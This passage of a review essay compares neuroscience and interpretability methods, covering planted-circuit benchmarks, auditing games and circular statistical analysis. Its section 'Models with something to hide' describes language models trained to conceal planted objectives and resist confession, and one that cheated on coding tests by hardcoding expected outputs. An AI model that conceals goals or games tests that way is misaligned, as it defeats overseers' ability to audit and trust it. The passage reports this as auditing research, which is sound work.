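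The closest counterpart to fMRI was the switching averaged across a patch of the chip and smoothed over time. These averages looked a lot like brain recordings. Their power fell with frequency roughly according to a power law, which researchers often take as a sign that a brain is at a critical point between order and disorder. Each patch also had its own rhythms. Many neuroscientists think such rhythms may be how brain regions communicate, but in the chip they are a by-product of repeated steps, and their particular frequencies have no function.

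Granger causality, which neuroscientists use to work out which region influences which, did slightly better. It compares two predictions of a signal Y:

Y(t) = Σ aᵢ·Y(t−i) + error

Y(t) = Σ aᵢ·Y(t−i) + Σ bᵢ·X(t−i) + error

X is said to "Granger-cause" Y if adding X's past improves a prediction of Y made from Y's own past. Applied to five parts of the chip, the method correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go, and that the decoder affects the chip's status bits. But it also found communication between two independent halves of the decoder during Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers during Pitfall. Someone who didn't already know how the chip works could not have told which findings were correct.

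Finally, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors and looked for a few underlying patterns. They used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table of activity X, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, as a product W·H. H contains a handful of time courses, and W gives how strongly each transistor follows each of them. They chose six time courses by hand because six gave the most interpretable results. They compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew, and found close matches to the two phases of the chip's clock and to the signal for reading or writing memory. The method did find real and important signals, but knowing that a processor has a clock explains very little about how it processes information. Neuroscientists also have no list of known signals to compare with.

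### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

In the lesion study, forcing any one of certain transistors on stops Donkey Kong from starting but not the other two games. Jonas and Kording suggest, tongue in cheek, that "perhaps there is a Donkey Kong transistor". The result shows that Donkey Kong needs the transistor to start and the other games do not. But the transistor's function cannot be specific to Donkey Kong, because the chip came out in 1975 and the game in 1981. The transistor does some small job, perhaps inside an adder, that Donkey Kong happens to depend on before it draws its first picture.

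The label also depends on which games the researchers tried. Suppose removing one of the 200 transistors that affect two games stops Donkey Kong and Space Invaders but not Pitfall. If Jonas and Kording had left out Space Invaders, that transistor would have looked specific to Donkey Kong, even though its function would have been the same. Testing a fourth game could likewise remove the label from any of the 186 transistors that have it. Researchers who ablate units in a trained network risk the same mistake when they name a unit after the only task, out of the few they tried, that fails without it.

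### Objections to the study

An obvious objection is that brains differ from chips. Jonas and Kording acknowledge that neurons are slower and messier than transistors, work in parallel on a far larger scale, and have many more inputs. But they reply that the chip should be the easier case, because it has one type of component and no randomness, and researchers can reach every part of it. Their reply is only partly convincing, since some methods may rely on properties that brains have and chips lack.

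In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests that we may learn more from lesions in a brain than in a chip, because a chip usually either runs or crashes. In 2018, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues recorded nearly every neuron in larval zebrafish as the fish swam against a simulated current, then destroyed small groups of neurons with a laser. The fish's swimming changed by degrees. But after damage to one area thought to be important for swimming, the fish swam more often, which shows how poorly a neuron's activity can predict what happens without it.

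The methods' failure on the chip shows that sharp tuning curves, power laws and regional rhythms can appear in a system where they explain almost nothing. Finding these patterns in a brain is therefore not enough, by itself, to show that anyone understands the brain. The failure doesn't prove that any particular finding about the brain is wrong.

Another objection is that starting a video game engages nearly everything the chip can do. Jonas and Kording acknowledge this, and say the lesions would have meant more if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They answer that neuroscientists have the same problem, because hardly any behaviour depends on only one process. But neuroscientists use contrasts to deal with this problem, and the study never used one. Comparing two programs that differ only in whether they add would have been a fairer test. Jonas and Kording say they tested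 the "naïve use" of these methods, so we still don't know how well a careful experimenter would have done.

Benster describes how better experiments might work. A researcher could vary the voltages on a single transistor until its behaviour was clear, then do the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with an adder. Together with the wiring diagram, the results could produce a description that would satisfy an engineer. The plan is hard to apply to the brain beyond the single neuron, because nobody knows what the next larger modules are, or whether the brain has such a hierarchy at all.

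Jonas and Kording think the most obvious help would have come from better theories, since anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. This is a good argument for starting from a theory, as cognitive neuroscientists do. But the chip does contain adders, so the example doesn't show what a search would find if the theory named a part that didn't exist.

They advised testing methods on known systems before trusting them on unknown ones. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) recommends the same for research on tinnitus. Interpretability researchers have gone further and built networks with known workings to test their methods on.

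### Networks with known circuits

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer. One of the programs calculates, at each position in a text, what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled network, one layer sets a variable to 1 wherever the letter is "x" and to 0 elsewhere. An attention layer, which moves information between positions, then averages this variable over the letters so far. Each variable has its own place in the activations, so researchers can easily check whether an interpretability method finds it.

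Unlike ordinary networks, these networks have mostly zero weights and no superposition, so a method could do well on them and fail on an ordinary network. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore provides 86 small transformers that were trained to carry out known programs and have weights more like those of ordinary networks. Each has a known circuit, the set of components and connections that does the task.

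To build the circuit in, they ran the program on one input but gave one of its variables the value it would have had on another input. They made the same swap in the component assigned to that variable, and training penalised any difference between the two outputs. This alone is not enough, because components outside the circuit can quietly do part of the work. So they also swapped the activations of those components and penalised any change in the output. The full training loss has three parts:

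loss = errors on ordinary inputs + mismatch after swaps inside the circuit + w · changes after swaps outside it

where w sets the weight of the last part.

Two methods for finding circuits had seemed about equally good when tested on circuits that people had worked out by hand. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter to the output, while subnetwork probing learns which components it can mask. On 16 InterpBench networks, where the correct answers are known, ACDC was clearly better than the version of subnetwork probing that masks whole components (p ≈ 0.0004).

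Nobody has such answers for ordinary language models, so researchers usually measure faithfulness instead. They replace the activations outside a proposed circuit with those from a different input, and see how much of the behaviour survives. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is how strongly the model's output favours the right answer, N is the whole network, C is the network with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the network with everything replaced. A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour has f = 1.

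*MIB* also includes one network with a planted circuit. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". One method replaces each connection in turn and measures the exact effect. In GPT-2, it found circuits that matched the model's behaviour about as well as any other method's, but it did worse than chance on the planted circuit. The score there is roughly the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it. The method scored 0.28, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking of the connections and 0.81 for the best method. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they used too few examples, because the method is slow, or that testing connections separately misses those that matter only in combination.

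The newest scores are much higher. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, tested their own and older methods on 16 networks with planted circuits, and the leading methods reached a median score of about 0.95. Even with that score, a method can miss much of a circuit, because circuits are small. In a network with 262 connections, 15 of them in the circuit, a score of 0.95 means that the average circuit connection still ranks below about 12 of the 247 others. When Tan and colleagues let each method choose no more connections than the true circuit has, the methods typically recovered between 36% and 59% of it.

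They also found that a proposed circuit can preserve a network's behaviour without containing the planted connections. One form of subnetwork probing matched the behaviour much more closely than their own method did, but was only about as good at finding the planted circuit. So even a highly faithful circuit in a real model may not be the one the model uses. *CircuitKIT* (2026) points out that faithfulness scores also depend on whether researchers replace the removed parts with zeros, averages or activations from another input, and that this choice can reverse the ranking of methods.

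Unfortunately, the latest competition focused on faithfulness. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports clear gains on *MIB*'s ordinary models, several of them from combining existing methods, but it gives no score on the planted circuit for any submitted method.

### Models with something to hide

Safety researchers have built larger tests by training language models to keep a secret and asking auditors to find it. The simplest design in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) uses a model that gives hints about a word it has been trained never to say, and the auditor has to guess the word. *Activation Oracles* (2025) uses models like these to test a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

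A more elaborate game from 2025 used a model trained on 52 false claims about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that they prefer recipes with chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training taught the model to hide what it had learned. Three of four human teams uncovered its objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) compared token predictions and found words such as "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "poetry", which point to specific claims among the 52.

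*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted three objectives, including the promotion of an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, in models from two families. The feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. But the researchers ranked features by comparing text that showed the objective with control text, so they already knew where the objective would appear. An auditor looking for an unknown objective could not make that comparison.

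Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each model on either example conversations showing the behaviour or invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess. An AI agent interviewed each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses at what the behaviour was. It did this 16 times for each model and tool.

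| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model has it write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| A helper model writes the openings of its answers | No | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Tools that look inside the model helped with some of the easier models, raising the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools made the agent slightly worse. Steering with the honesty direction, derived by the kind of subtraction described in the previous section, often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

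Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, although for one group of models trained to be sceptical of AI regulation they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. In another case, the features pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the model had learned to cheat on coding problems by writing the expected test results into its programs, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code. Like Jonas and Kording when they found the clock signal, it had found something real but was not much closer to an explanation. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such tools.

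### From planted structures to learned ones

Gupta and colleagues call their benchmark a worst-case analysis. They argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in these small networks will not give faithful results in the largest language models. Jonas and Kording said much the same about processors and brains. But planted structures can also be difficult to find because of how they were planted. The gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues trained the networks until they followed the program perfectly. Some of the methods depend on gradients and may have done badly only because the gradients were so small.

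Success rates are even harder to generalise to other models, because they depend on how researchers planted the structure. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% for models trained on conversations with the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these is more like a model that picks up a bad objective by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all of their models may be too easy to audit, since training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, while a behaviour that develops over ordinary training may be spread more widely.

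Researchers also plant structures they can describe, whereas a model may learn one that matches no description they would think of. Mueller and colleagues may have run into this when they tested methods for finding the "carry the one" step in two-digit addition. If some features of a model hold the carry, then copying them from 30 + 47, which has no carry, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. The features the methods picked out did this no better than chance in Gemma 2 and only slightly better in Llama 3.1. The models may not carry at all, or they may represent the carry in a form these methods can't detect. If the researchers had planted the carry themselves, they would have known that the methods were at fault.

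Finally, every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behavior, and a run counts as a success if any of the ten guesses is right. Someone auditing a newly trained model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and can't accept nine wrong guesses for every correct one.

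## Selecting on one set of data and testing on another

An auditor who makes ten guesses about a model will sometimes be right by luck. Brain researchers can make far more guesses, one for every voxel in a scan, and nobody can study every voxel in detail. They usually run a contrast and look more closely at the voxels that respond most strongly. This works well if they test their claims on different recordings from the ones they used to choose the voxels. Using the same recordings for both makes the analysis circular, and it can then seem to confirm false claims.

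### How selection picks up noise

Every measurement has two parts:

measured difference = true difference + noise

Suppose 1,000 voxels respond identically to two conditions, so that every true difference is zero. Noise pushes some measured differences up and others down. A researcher keeps the 50 voxels with the largest measured differences in favor of the first condition. If the noise is normally distributed, their average is about two standard deviations above zero. If she tests these voxels on the same data, she will wrongly conclude that they respond more strongly to the first condition. If she scans the person again, the new noise is as likely to be negative as positive, so their average falls to about zero. When voxels really do respond more strongly to one condition, selecting them this way exaggerates the difference.

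Sorting data can have the same effect as selecting it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) describes a hypothetical researcher who finds that a treatment has no overall effect on a group of neurons, then divides them by how active they were beforehand. The quiet neurons become more active and the busy ones less so, which looks like two opposite effects. But some of the quiet neurons were quiet only by chance, and would have become more active without any treatment. Someone who steers a language model and reports the improvement on the prompts it had answered worst can make the same mistake, if the model's answers vary from run to run.

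Selection doesn't bias the results when noise in the data doesn't affect what is selected. For example, a researcher who chooses to study the whole amygdala based on its anatomical location can use all her recordings for the test.

Statisticians have long known about the problem. *Inference conditional on selection* (2026), a review of methods for dealing with it, quotes a 1949 warning by Tjalling Koopmans and a 1992 complaint by Leo Breiman, who called the practice "a quiet scandal in the statistical community". The review partly blames introductory textbooks, which teach students to try different variables and then calculate p-values as if they had chosen the variables in advance.

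### Decoding a task from random numbers

The best-known demonstration in brain research is *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009), which reviewed all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. In 57 of them (42%), at least one analysis selected data and then tested a related claim on the same data. Another 20 described their methods too briefly to tell. Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not conclude that the main claims of all 57 papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on the circular analysis and they could not tell how large each distortion was.

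To show how large it can be, they reanalysed an experiment in which people looked at pictures of objects and judged, in one task, whether the object was animate and, in the other, whether it was pleasant. The question was whether activity in the inferior temporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects, reveals the object's category and the task. The researchers first picked every voxel in the area that differed between any two conditions. Then they divided the data, training a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and testing it on the even-numbered ones. It identified both the category and the task with over 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

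They then put random numbers through the same analysis and got equivalent results. The classifier never trained on the test runs, but the researchers had used those runs to pick the voxels, so they had kept voxels whose noise happened to look alike in both halves of the data. When they picked voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so the circular analysis had created that result. Accuracy for the object category fell to about 75% but remained significant, so that finding was real but had been exaggerated.

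Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that training a classifier is a form of selection, since it gives some voxels more weight than others. With 100 voxels and 100 activity patterns, a linear classifier can separate any two groups perfectly, even if the patterns are pure noise. Researchers in the field know this and don't report accuracy on the training data. Choosing voxels with the same data used for testing can let in the same noise, though the problem is less obvious.

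A second demonstration shows that strict statistics do not prevent the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain with an active region of 100 voxels that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the region with the contrast A − D, correcting for the number of voxels tested, and then compared A with B in those voxels. A valid test at p < 0.05 should falsely find a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs did so in 20 of 100. At p < 0.01, it did so in 9 of 100.

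Correcting for multiple comparisons makes researchers unlikely to report an active region where there is none. Without this correction, researchers once found "activity" in a dead salmon. But the correction doesn't make the region's outline accurate. Voxels at the edge are more likely to be included if noise has raised their response to A, so the region as a whole seems to respond more strongly to A than to B.

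Some researchers try to avoid this by selecting voxels with one contrast and testing an unrelated one. For example, they might choose voxels that respond strongly to A and B together, then test the difference between A and B. This can still go wrong if they have more data for A than for B. The estimate for B is then noisier, so the selected voxels are more often ones where noise raised the measured response to B, which makes the estimate of A − B too low.

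### Correlations that were too high

In the same year, researchers disagreed about studies that linked brain activity to personality and emotion. One study had scanned 13 people while others excluded them from a game, and reported a correlation of 0.88 between the participants' distress and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a different region to angry speech. *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition* (Vul, Harris and colleagues, 2009) argued that such correlations were implausibly high.

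Their argument starts from reliability, which is how well a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it on the same people. Unreliable measures weaken any correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues estimated from earlier research that personality questionnaires have a reliability of about 0.8 and fMRI measures about 0.7 or less. Even if brain activity and personality were perfectly correlated, the highest correlation researchers could expect to measure would be √(0.8 × 0.7), which Vul and colleagues rounded down to 0.74.

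Vul and colleagues collected 55 articles with 274 significant correlations and asked the researchers how they had calculated them. They received replies for 53 of the articles. In 28 of these, the researchers had correlated activity in every voxel with questionnaire scores, kept the voxels with the highest correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels using the same data. Vul and colleagues did the same with random noise for 10 simulated people and 10,000 voxels, and got correlations of about 0.8. They also searched 3,315 stocks over ten trading days and found that temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, predicted the prices of certain stocks with a correlation of −0.87.

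Their survey also explains how circular analysis can create a difference between groups. One study reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy in men (0.88) but not women (−0.03), while activity in part of the temporal lobe correlated with it in women (0.88) but not men (−0.07). The researchers had chosen the location in the insula because of its correlation in men and the one in the temporal lobe because of its correlation in women. In each location, the high correlation came from a circular analysis and the low one from an independent analysis, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

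In *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied that searching the whole brain for correlations is a single valid test. They also argued that studies of the usual size would rarely get such large correlations from noise alone, and that the ceiling of 0.74 rested on inaccurate assumptions. The average bias, which they calculated from Vul and colleagues' own figures, was only about 0.12 by their account.

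Vul and colleagues replied in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies"* (2009) that they had traced 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 to circular analyses. The studies that reported correlations of 0.8 averaged 12 participants, compared with 18 for all the studies, and noise produces large correlations much more easily in small samples. They rejected the estimate of 0.12 because the size of the bias varies unpredictably from study to study. They knew of only one reanalysis with independent data, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the variation between people that brain activity explained from about 66% to about 31%.

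By then both sides accepted that the published correlations were inflated, and Vul and colleagues accepted that a properly corrected search of the whole brain can show that a correlation exists. Lieberman and colleagues said that researchers had reported the correlations only to describe what the search had found. This is hard to reconcile with a 2005 paper that Lieberman co-wrote, which compared one such correlation with an ordinary one and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much variation as a questionnaire.

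Yarkoni (2009) put more of the blame on small samples. In his example, the true correlation is 0.4, and a study has 20 participants and uses a threshold of p < 0.005. With a two-sided test, only correlations above about 0.6 can pass that threshold, so every significant result overstates the true correlation by at least half. A second dataset is still the way to find the real size of the effect, but it has to be large enough to measure it.

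### Known facts that return as discoveries

*Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (Rubinov, 2023) extends the idea of circular analysis to findings that add nothing to existing knowledge, even if they hold up in any number of new datasets. Rubinov calls an analysis circular if researchers accept a hypothesis because it passed a test that it was almost certain to pass.

Network neuroscientists treat the brain as a set of regions joined by connections. They have known for some time that sensory and motor regions form tight clusters, and that some other regions have unusually many connections. Many studies also report that the brain is a "small world", meaning that it has many triangles of connected regions and many shortcuts between distant ones. But any network made of connected clusters is a small world. Researchers typically compare the brain with random networks in which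 each region keeps its number of connections but the clusters are gone. The brain stands out in this comparison because of its clusters, which researchers already knew about.

Rubinov gives a worked example with a small artificial network and an invented property called a "controllable core", a group of regions that needs little stimulation to become active. The network scored 3.02 on this property. Random networks without its clusters had a median score of 2.72, a significant difference (p < 0.01). Random networks that kept the clusters had a median of 3.00, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.36).

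Rubinov then evaluated network-neuroscience studies from ten journals over five recent years and judged that 56% contained at least one analysis of this kind. Extrapolating to the whole field gives more than three thousand studies in a decade. Rubinov acknowledges that this is a rough estimate, because the sample may not represent the field and the search may have missed some papers. The estimate also depends on one researcher's view of what the field already knew. Rubinov did not assess how many of the studies' main conclusions were affected.

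Splitting the data does not protect against this, because the clusters will be in the second half too. The emotion circuits that Keeman criticised have a similar problem. If such a circuit detects only emotion words, it will still pass a test on thousands of new texts that contain those words. It will also easily outperform a random direction in the network, but that would show only that the model represents words, which nobody doubted. To test whether the circuit detects more than the words, researchers would need to compare it with a direction that detects only the words.

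### The best of 32 layers

Researchers who look for a concept in a language model often train a probe on every layer and report the layer where it works best. If they choose that layer by its score on the test examples, the score they report is too high.

Suppose a model has 32 layers, none of which contains any information about the concept. A researcher tests one probe per layer on the same 100 examples, half of which have the concept. Each probe is only guessing, so it gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. If the probes guess independently, the best of the 32 will on average be about 2.07 standard deviations above 50:

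expected best score ≈ 50 + 2.07 × 5 ≈ 60

So the researcher can expect to report an accuracy of about 60% for a concept that isn't there. A single probe chosen in advance would get 60 or more right only about 3% of the time, so that result would count as significant on a standard test. But the best of 32 probes would do so about 60% of the time.

Real layers are not independent, because they all add to the same list of numbers. Neighbouring layers therefore have similar activations, and their probes make many of the same mistakes. If all 32 probes gave identical answers, the expected best score would be 50%. If each pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the expected best score, in percent, is about 50 + 2.07 × 5 × √(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.8, this is between 54% and 55%. Using more test examples also brings the expected best score closer to 50%. With 10,000 examples, it would be only about 51%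 even if the 32 layers were independent.

Few researchers have measured this inflation in real models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares the best of twelve layers with a layer chosen on separate data, and finds a difference of 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. The check mattered because the study compares models of different sizes. In its preliminary runs, deeper models had more layers to choose from, which alone could have made them look better. Under the final method, the inflation mostly did not grow with depth.

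An error of two points is tiny compared with what Kriegeskorte and colleagues found, and choosing the best of a few layers on a large test set is probably a minor fault. Choosing among features is riskier. If a researcher tests 16,000 independent features on 100 examples and none is related to the concept, the best will still score about 70%.

Small test sets can hold even less information than their size suggests. *PRISM* (2026), a study of steering in models that use software tools, warns that its best layer's score is not independent confirmation, because the score does not account for the choice among many layers. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 10,000 random resamples of their validation data. In one comparison, 3,491 of these contained only safe or only unsafe responses, so they could not calculate a score that averages over the two. One would expect about that share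 if only one of ten independent cases belonged to the rarer class (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

To steer a model, a researcher has to choose both a layer and a strength, and the choice can greatly affect the result. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) describes adding directions to a model's activations and asking the model to locate the change. The model answered correctly 37.7% of the time at one fixed layer and strength, and 89.6% of the time when the researchers selected the setting for this measure. They chose settings using two random seeds and scored them on a third, so circularity does not explain the difference. But the size of the difference shows how much luck could affect the score if someone chose and scored settings on the same few trials. The researchers also acknowledge that they chose the fixed setting for their main analysis after looking at the full set of results.

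### Labels and circuits

Labelling a feature is circular in a less obvious way. Suppose a researcher labels a feature "music" because the twenty passages that activate it most are all about music. If she then checks the label against the same twenty passages, it will fit, because she chose it to describe them.

In 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that testing on fresh passages may not be enough either. They looked at the sentences that most activated a given unit in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and often saw a clear pattern. When they repeated this with a different collection of text, the same unit often showed a different but equally clear pattern. The same happened with directions that combined several units. This is partly because any one collection, such as an encyclopedia or a set of questions from a website,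 covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A unit may respond to something complicated that looks like one simple concept within each collection. Checking a label on new sentences from the same collection would not have revealed this.

Circuit discovery has the same weakness. A method such as ACDC selects connections by measuring the model's output on a particular set of prompts. Some connections will seem to matter because of quirks in those prompts, such as the names in them. If a researcher uses the same prompts to measure how faithfully the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, the score will be too high. She should test the circuit on new prompts, including some that are worded differently.

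Testing a circuit on new prompts will not correct a flaw in the scoring method. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* that replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions in which the circuit works. The circuit might therefore score well only because it suits the altered conditions.

### Keeping the test data separate

The simplest remedy is to divide the data before looking at it, make all selections using one part, and test on the other. The noise in the two parts must be independent. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend assigning each scanner run entirely to one part, because measurements taken close together in time resemble each other. They also argue that the data used for selection are not wasted, because they let the researcher test a more specific hypothesis than would otherwise be possible.

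Examples given to a language model resemble each other when they come from the same template or describe the same person. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) searches 1,089 locations in a model for representations of demographic identity. It chooses locations using three question templates and scores them on a fourth. Its later experiments use each of 12 pairs of invented personas for 20 questions. Because the 240 answers are not independent, the paper calculates significance from the 12 pairs.

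Cross-validation uses the data more fully. The researcher divides it into, for example, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has been the test set once. She has to choose the voxels, layers or features again in each round, using only the training parts. If she chooses them once using all the data, she repeats the mistake that made a task seem decodable from random numbers. The same rule applies to localizers in language models.

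*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) follows this rule with 444 programming tasks and 50 random splits. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 splits, layer 29 in 13, and other layers in the rest. The score therefore describes the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, not any one layer. Researchers who report one "best layer" without such a check may be attributing to that layer something that several layers share.

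When there is too little data to divide, a researcher can include the search in the statistical test. *Readable, Faithful, Used* does this by shuffling the labels, measuring all 1,089 locations again and recording only the highest score. Repeating this many times shows how high the best location tends to score when there is nothing to find. The highest score with the real labels has to beat that.

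Many studies now select layers properly. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chooses among 32 layers by cross-validation on its training data, so the choice cannot bias the results on its other test sets. But a layer chosen fairly on one kind of data may be useless on another. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested ten probes on Llama 3.3, including some that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had developed to detect deception. For two of these, the standard procedure of choosing a layer on validation data picked layers 4 and 5, where the probes performed weakly or close to chance on most tests. The main results for these two instead use layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play examples, and the study reports both versions.

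For this reason, the final test should use material from a different source, written by other people or in another style. In brain research, this often means recruiting new participants. Makin and Orban de Xivry note that researchers can split their data by trial or by participant, but only a split by participant shows whether a finding applies to people whose data wasn't used in the selection. An interpretability researcher can get new test material for most concepts within a day.

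A researcher will probably need new test data more than once. If she looks at the test results, adjusts her probe and tests it again on the same examples, those examples have become part of the selection. *PRISM* keeps a final set that plays no part in choosing layers or evaluating probes. Once a researcher has used such a set to improve her method, she needs another.

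## Running the analysis where the structure cannot exist

Researchers can use new data to test whether a finding repeats. They also need to know whether their analysis would have found something similar in a system with nothing to find. The most direct way to check is to run the analysis on such a system, as four psychologists did in 2009 with a dead fish.

### A salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon into an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to work out what the people were feeling. Ten seconds of photographs alternated with twelve seconds of rest, and the analysis compared the scans from the two conditions, as it would for a living participant.

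Of the 8,064 voxels analyzed, 16 had a higher signal during the photographs than during rest at p < 0.001, a common cutoff at the time. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues report a cluster in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal column. When they corrected for the number of voxels tested, no voxels remained significant, even after they relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

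A short calculation explains the result. Suppose a researcher runs m tests where there is nothing to find, and each has a probability α of coming out positive by chance. Then

expected false positives = α · m

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − α)ᵐ

where the second line assumes that the tests are independent. For the salmon, 0.001 × 8,064 is about 8 voxels, and the chance of at least one is above 99.9%. Finding 16 instead of 8 isn't especially strange, because noise in neighbouring voxels tends to rise and fall together. False positives therefore come in clumps, and some scans have many more than the average.

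The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positive in the salmon below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05 / 8,064, or about 0.000006. The correction is stricter than necessary for brain images, because neighbouring voxels are not independent tests, and it hides some real activity. Other methods account for the smoothness of the image, or limit the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported.

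All the major software packages offered such corrections, but many researchers did not use them. Bennett and colleagues checked 490 fMRI studies published in five journals in 2008 and found that about 29% reported uncorrected results. At one conference poster session, 33 of 42 presenters had not corrected theirs. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* cites a count in which 41% of 241 studies from 2007 to 2012 reported no formal correction. Bennett and colleagues suspected that researchers avoided correction because they were afraid of losing their results.

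### Corrections that did not work

Many researchers test clusters of neighbouring voxels instead of single voxels. They first keep the voxels that pass a lenient cutoff, then check whether any cluster is larger than noise would produce. This check depends on a statistical model of the noise, and researchers had rarely tested such models against real scans.

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the three most common fMRI software packages on scans of healthy people who had only rested in the scanner. They made up the timing of a task nobody had performed, drew random groups of people, and used the packages to look for activity linked to the task or for differences between the groups. Any significant result was a false positive. They ran about 3 million of these analyses.

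Tests of single voxels were, if anything, too cautious, but tests of clusters gave too many false positives. In *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), on the NISOx blog, Nichols reports that with a cutoff of p = 0.01 for each voxel, 50% or more of the analyses found at least one cluster, when only 5% should have. A cutoff of p = 0.001 was much better, but the rates were still nearly always above 5%. An earlier version of the study, *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?* (2015), also tested an informal rule that required p < 0.001 and a cluster of at least ten voxels. With all but one of the software tools tested, this rule produced a false cluster in 50 to 90% of analyses.

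The main cause was that noise in real scans stays correlated over longer distances than the software assumed, so large clusters arise by chance more often. A permutation test avoids this assumption by shuffling people between the two groups many times and recording the size of the largest cluster each time, which shows how large a cluster chance can produce. In comparisons between two groups, this kept the false-positive rate at about 5%.

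*False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) collected headlines saying that a software bug could invalidate 15 years of brain research. The original article had encouraged such headlines by seeming to suggest that the problem affected all 40,000 published fMRI studies. Nichols regretted the number and roughly estimated that 3,500 papers had used the worst setting and another 13,000 had not corrected for multiple comparisons. Strong effects in those papers would probably survive a better analysis, but weak ones might be noise.

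Even researchers who all correct for the number of voxels can disagree. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk and asked whether the data supported nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one hypothesis, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result, compared with 5.7% for each of three others and between 21.4% and 37.1% for the remaining five. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

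The teams' maps were more alike than their conclusions. Before the teams applied a cutoff, most maps for the same hypothesis were positively correlated, and pooling them showed significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses. But at least four teams found a significant result for every hypothesis, so a laboratory that ran only one analysis could have published a positive finding on any of the nine. Researchers are still working out which analysis choices matter most. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides maps from 24 typical ways of analysing data from the same 1,080 people.

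### Untrained networks

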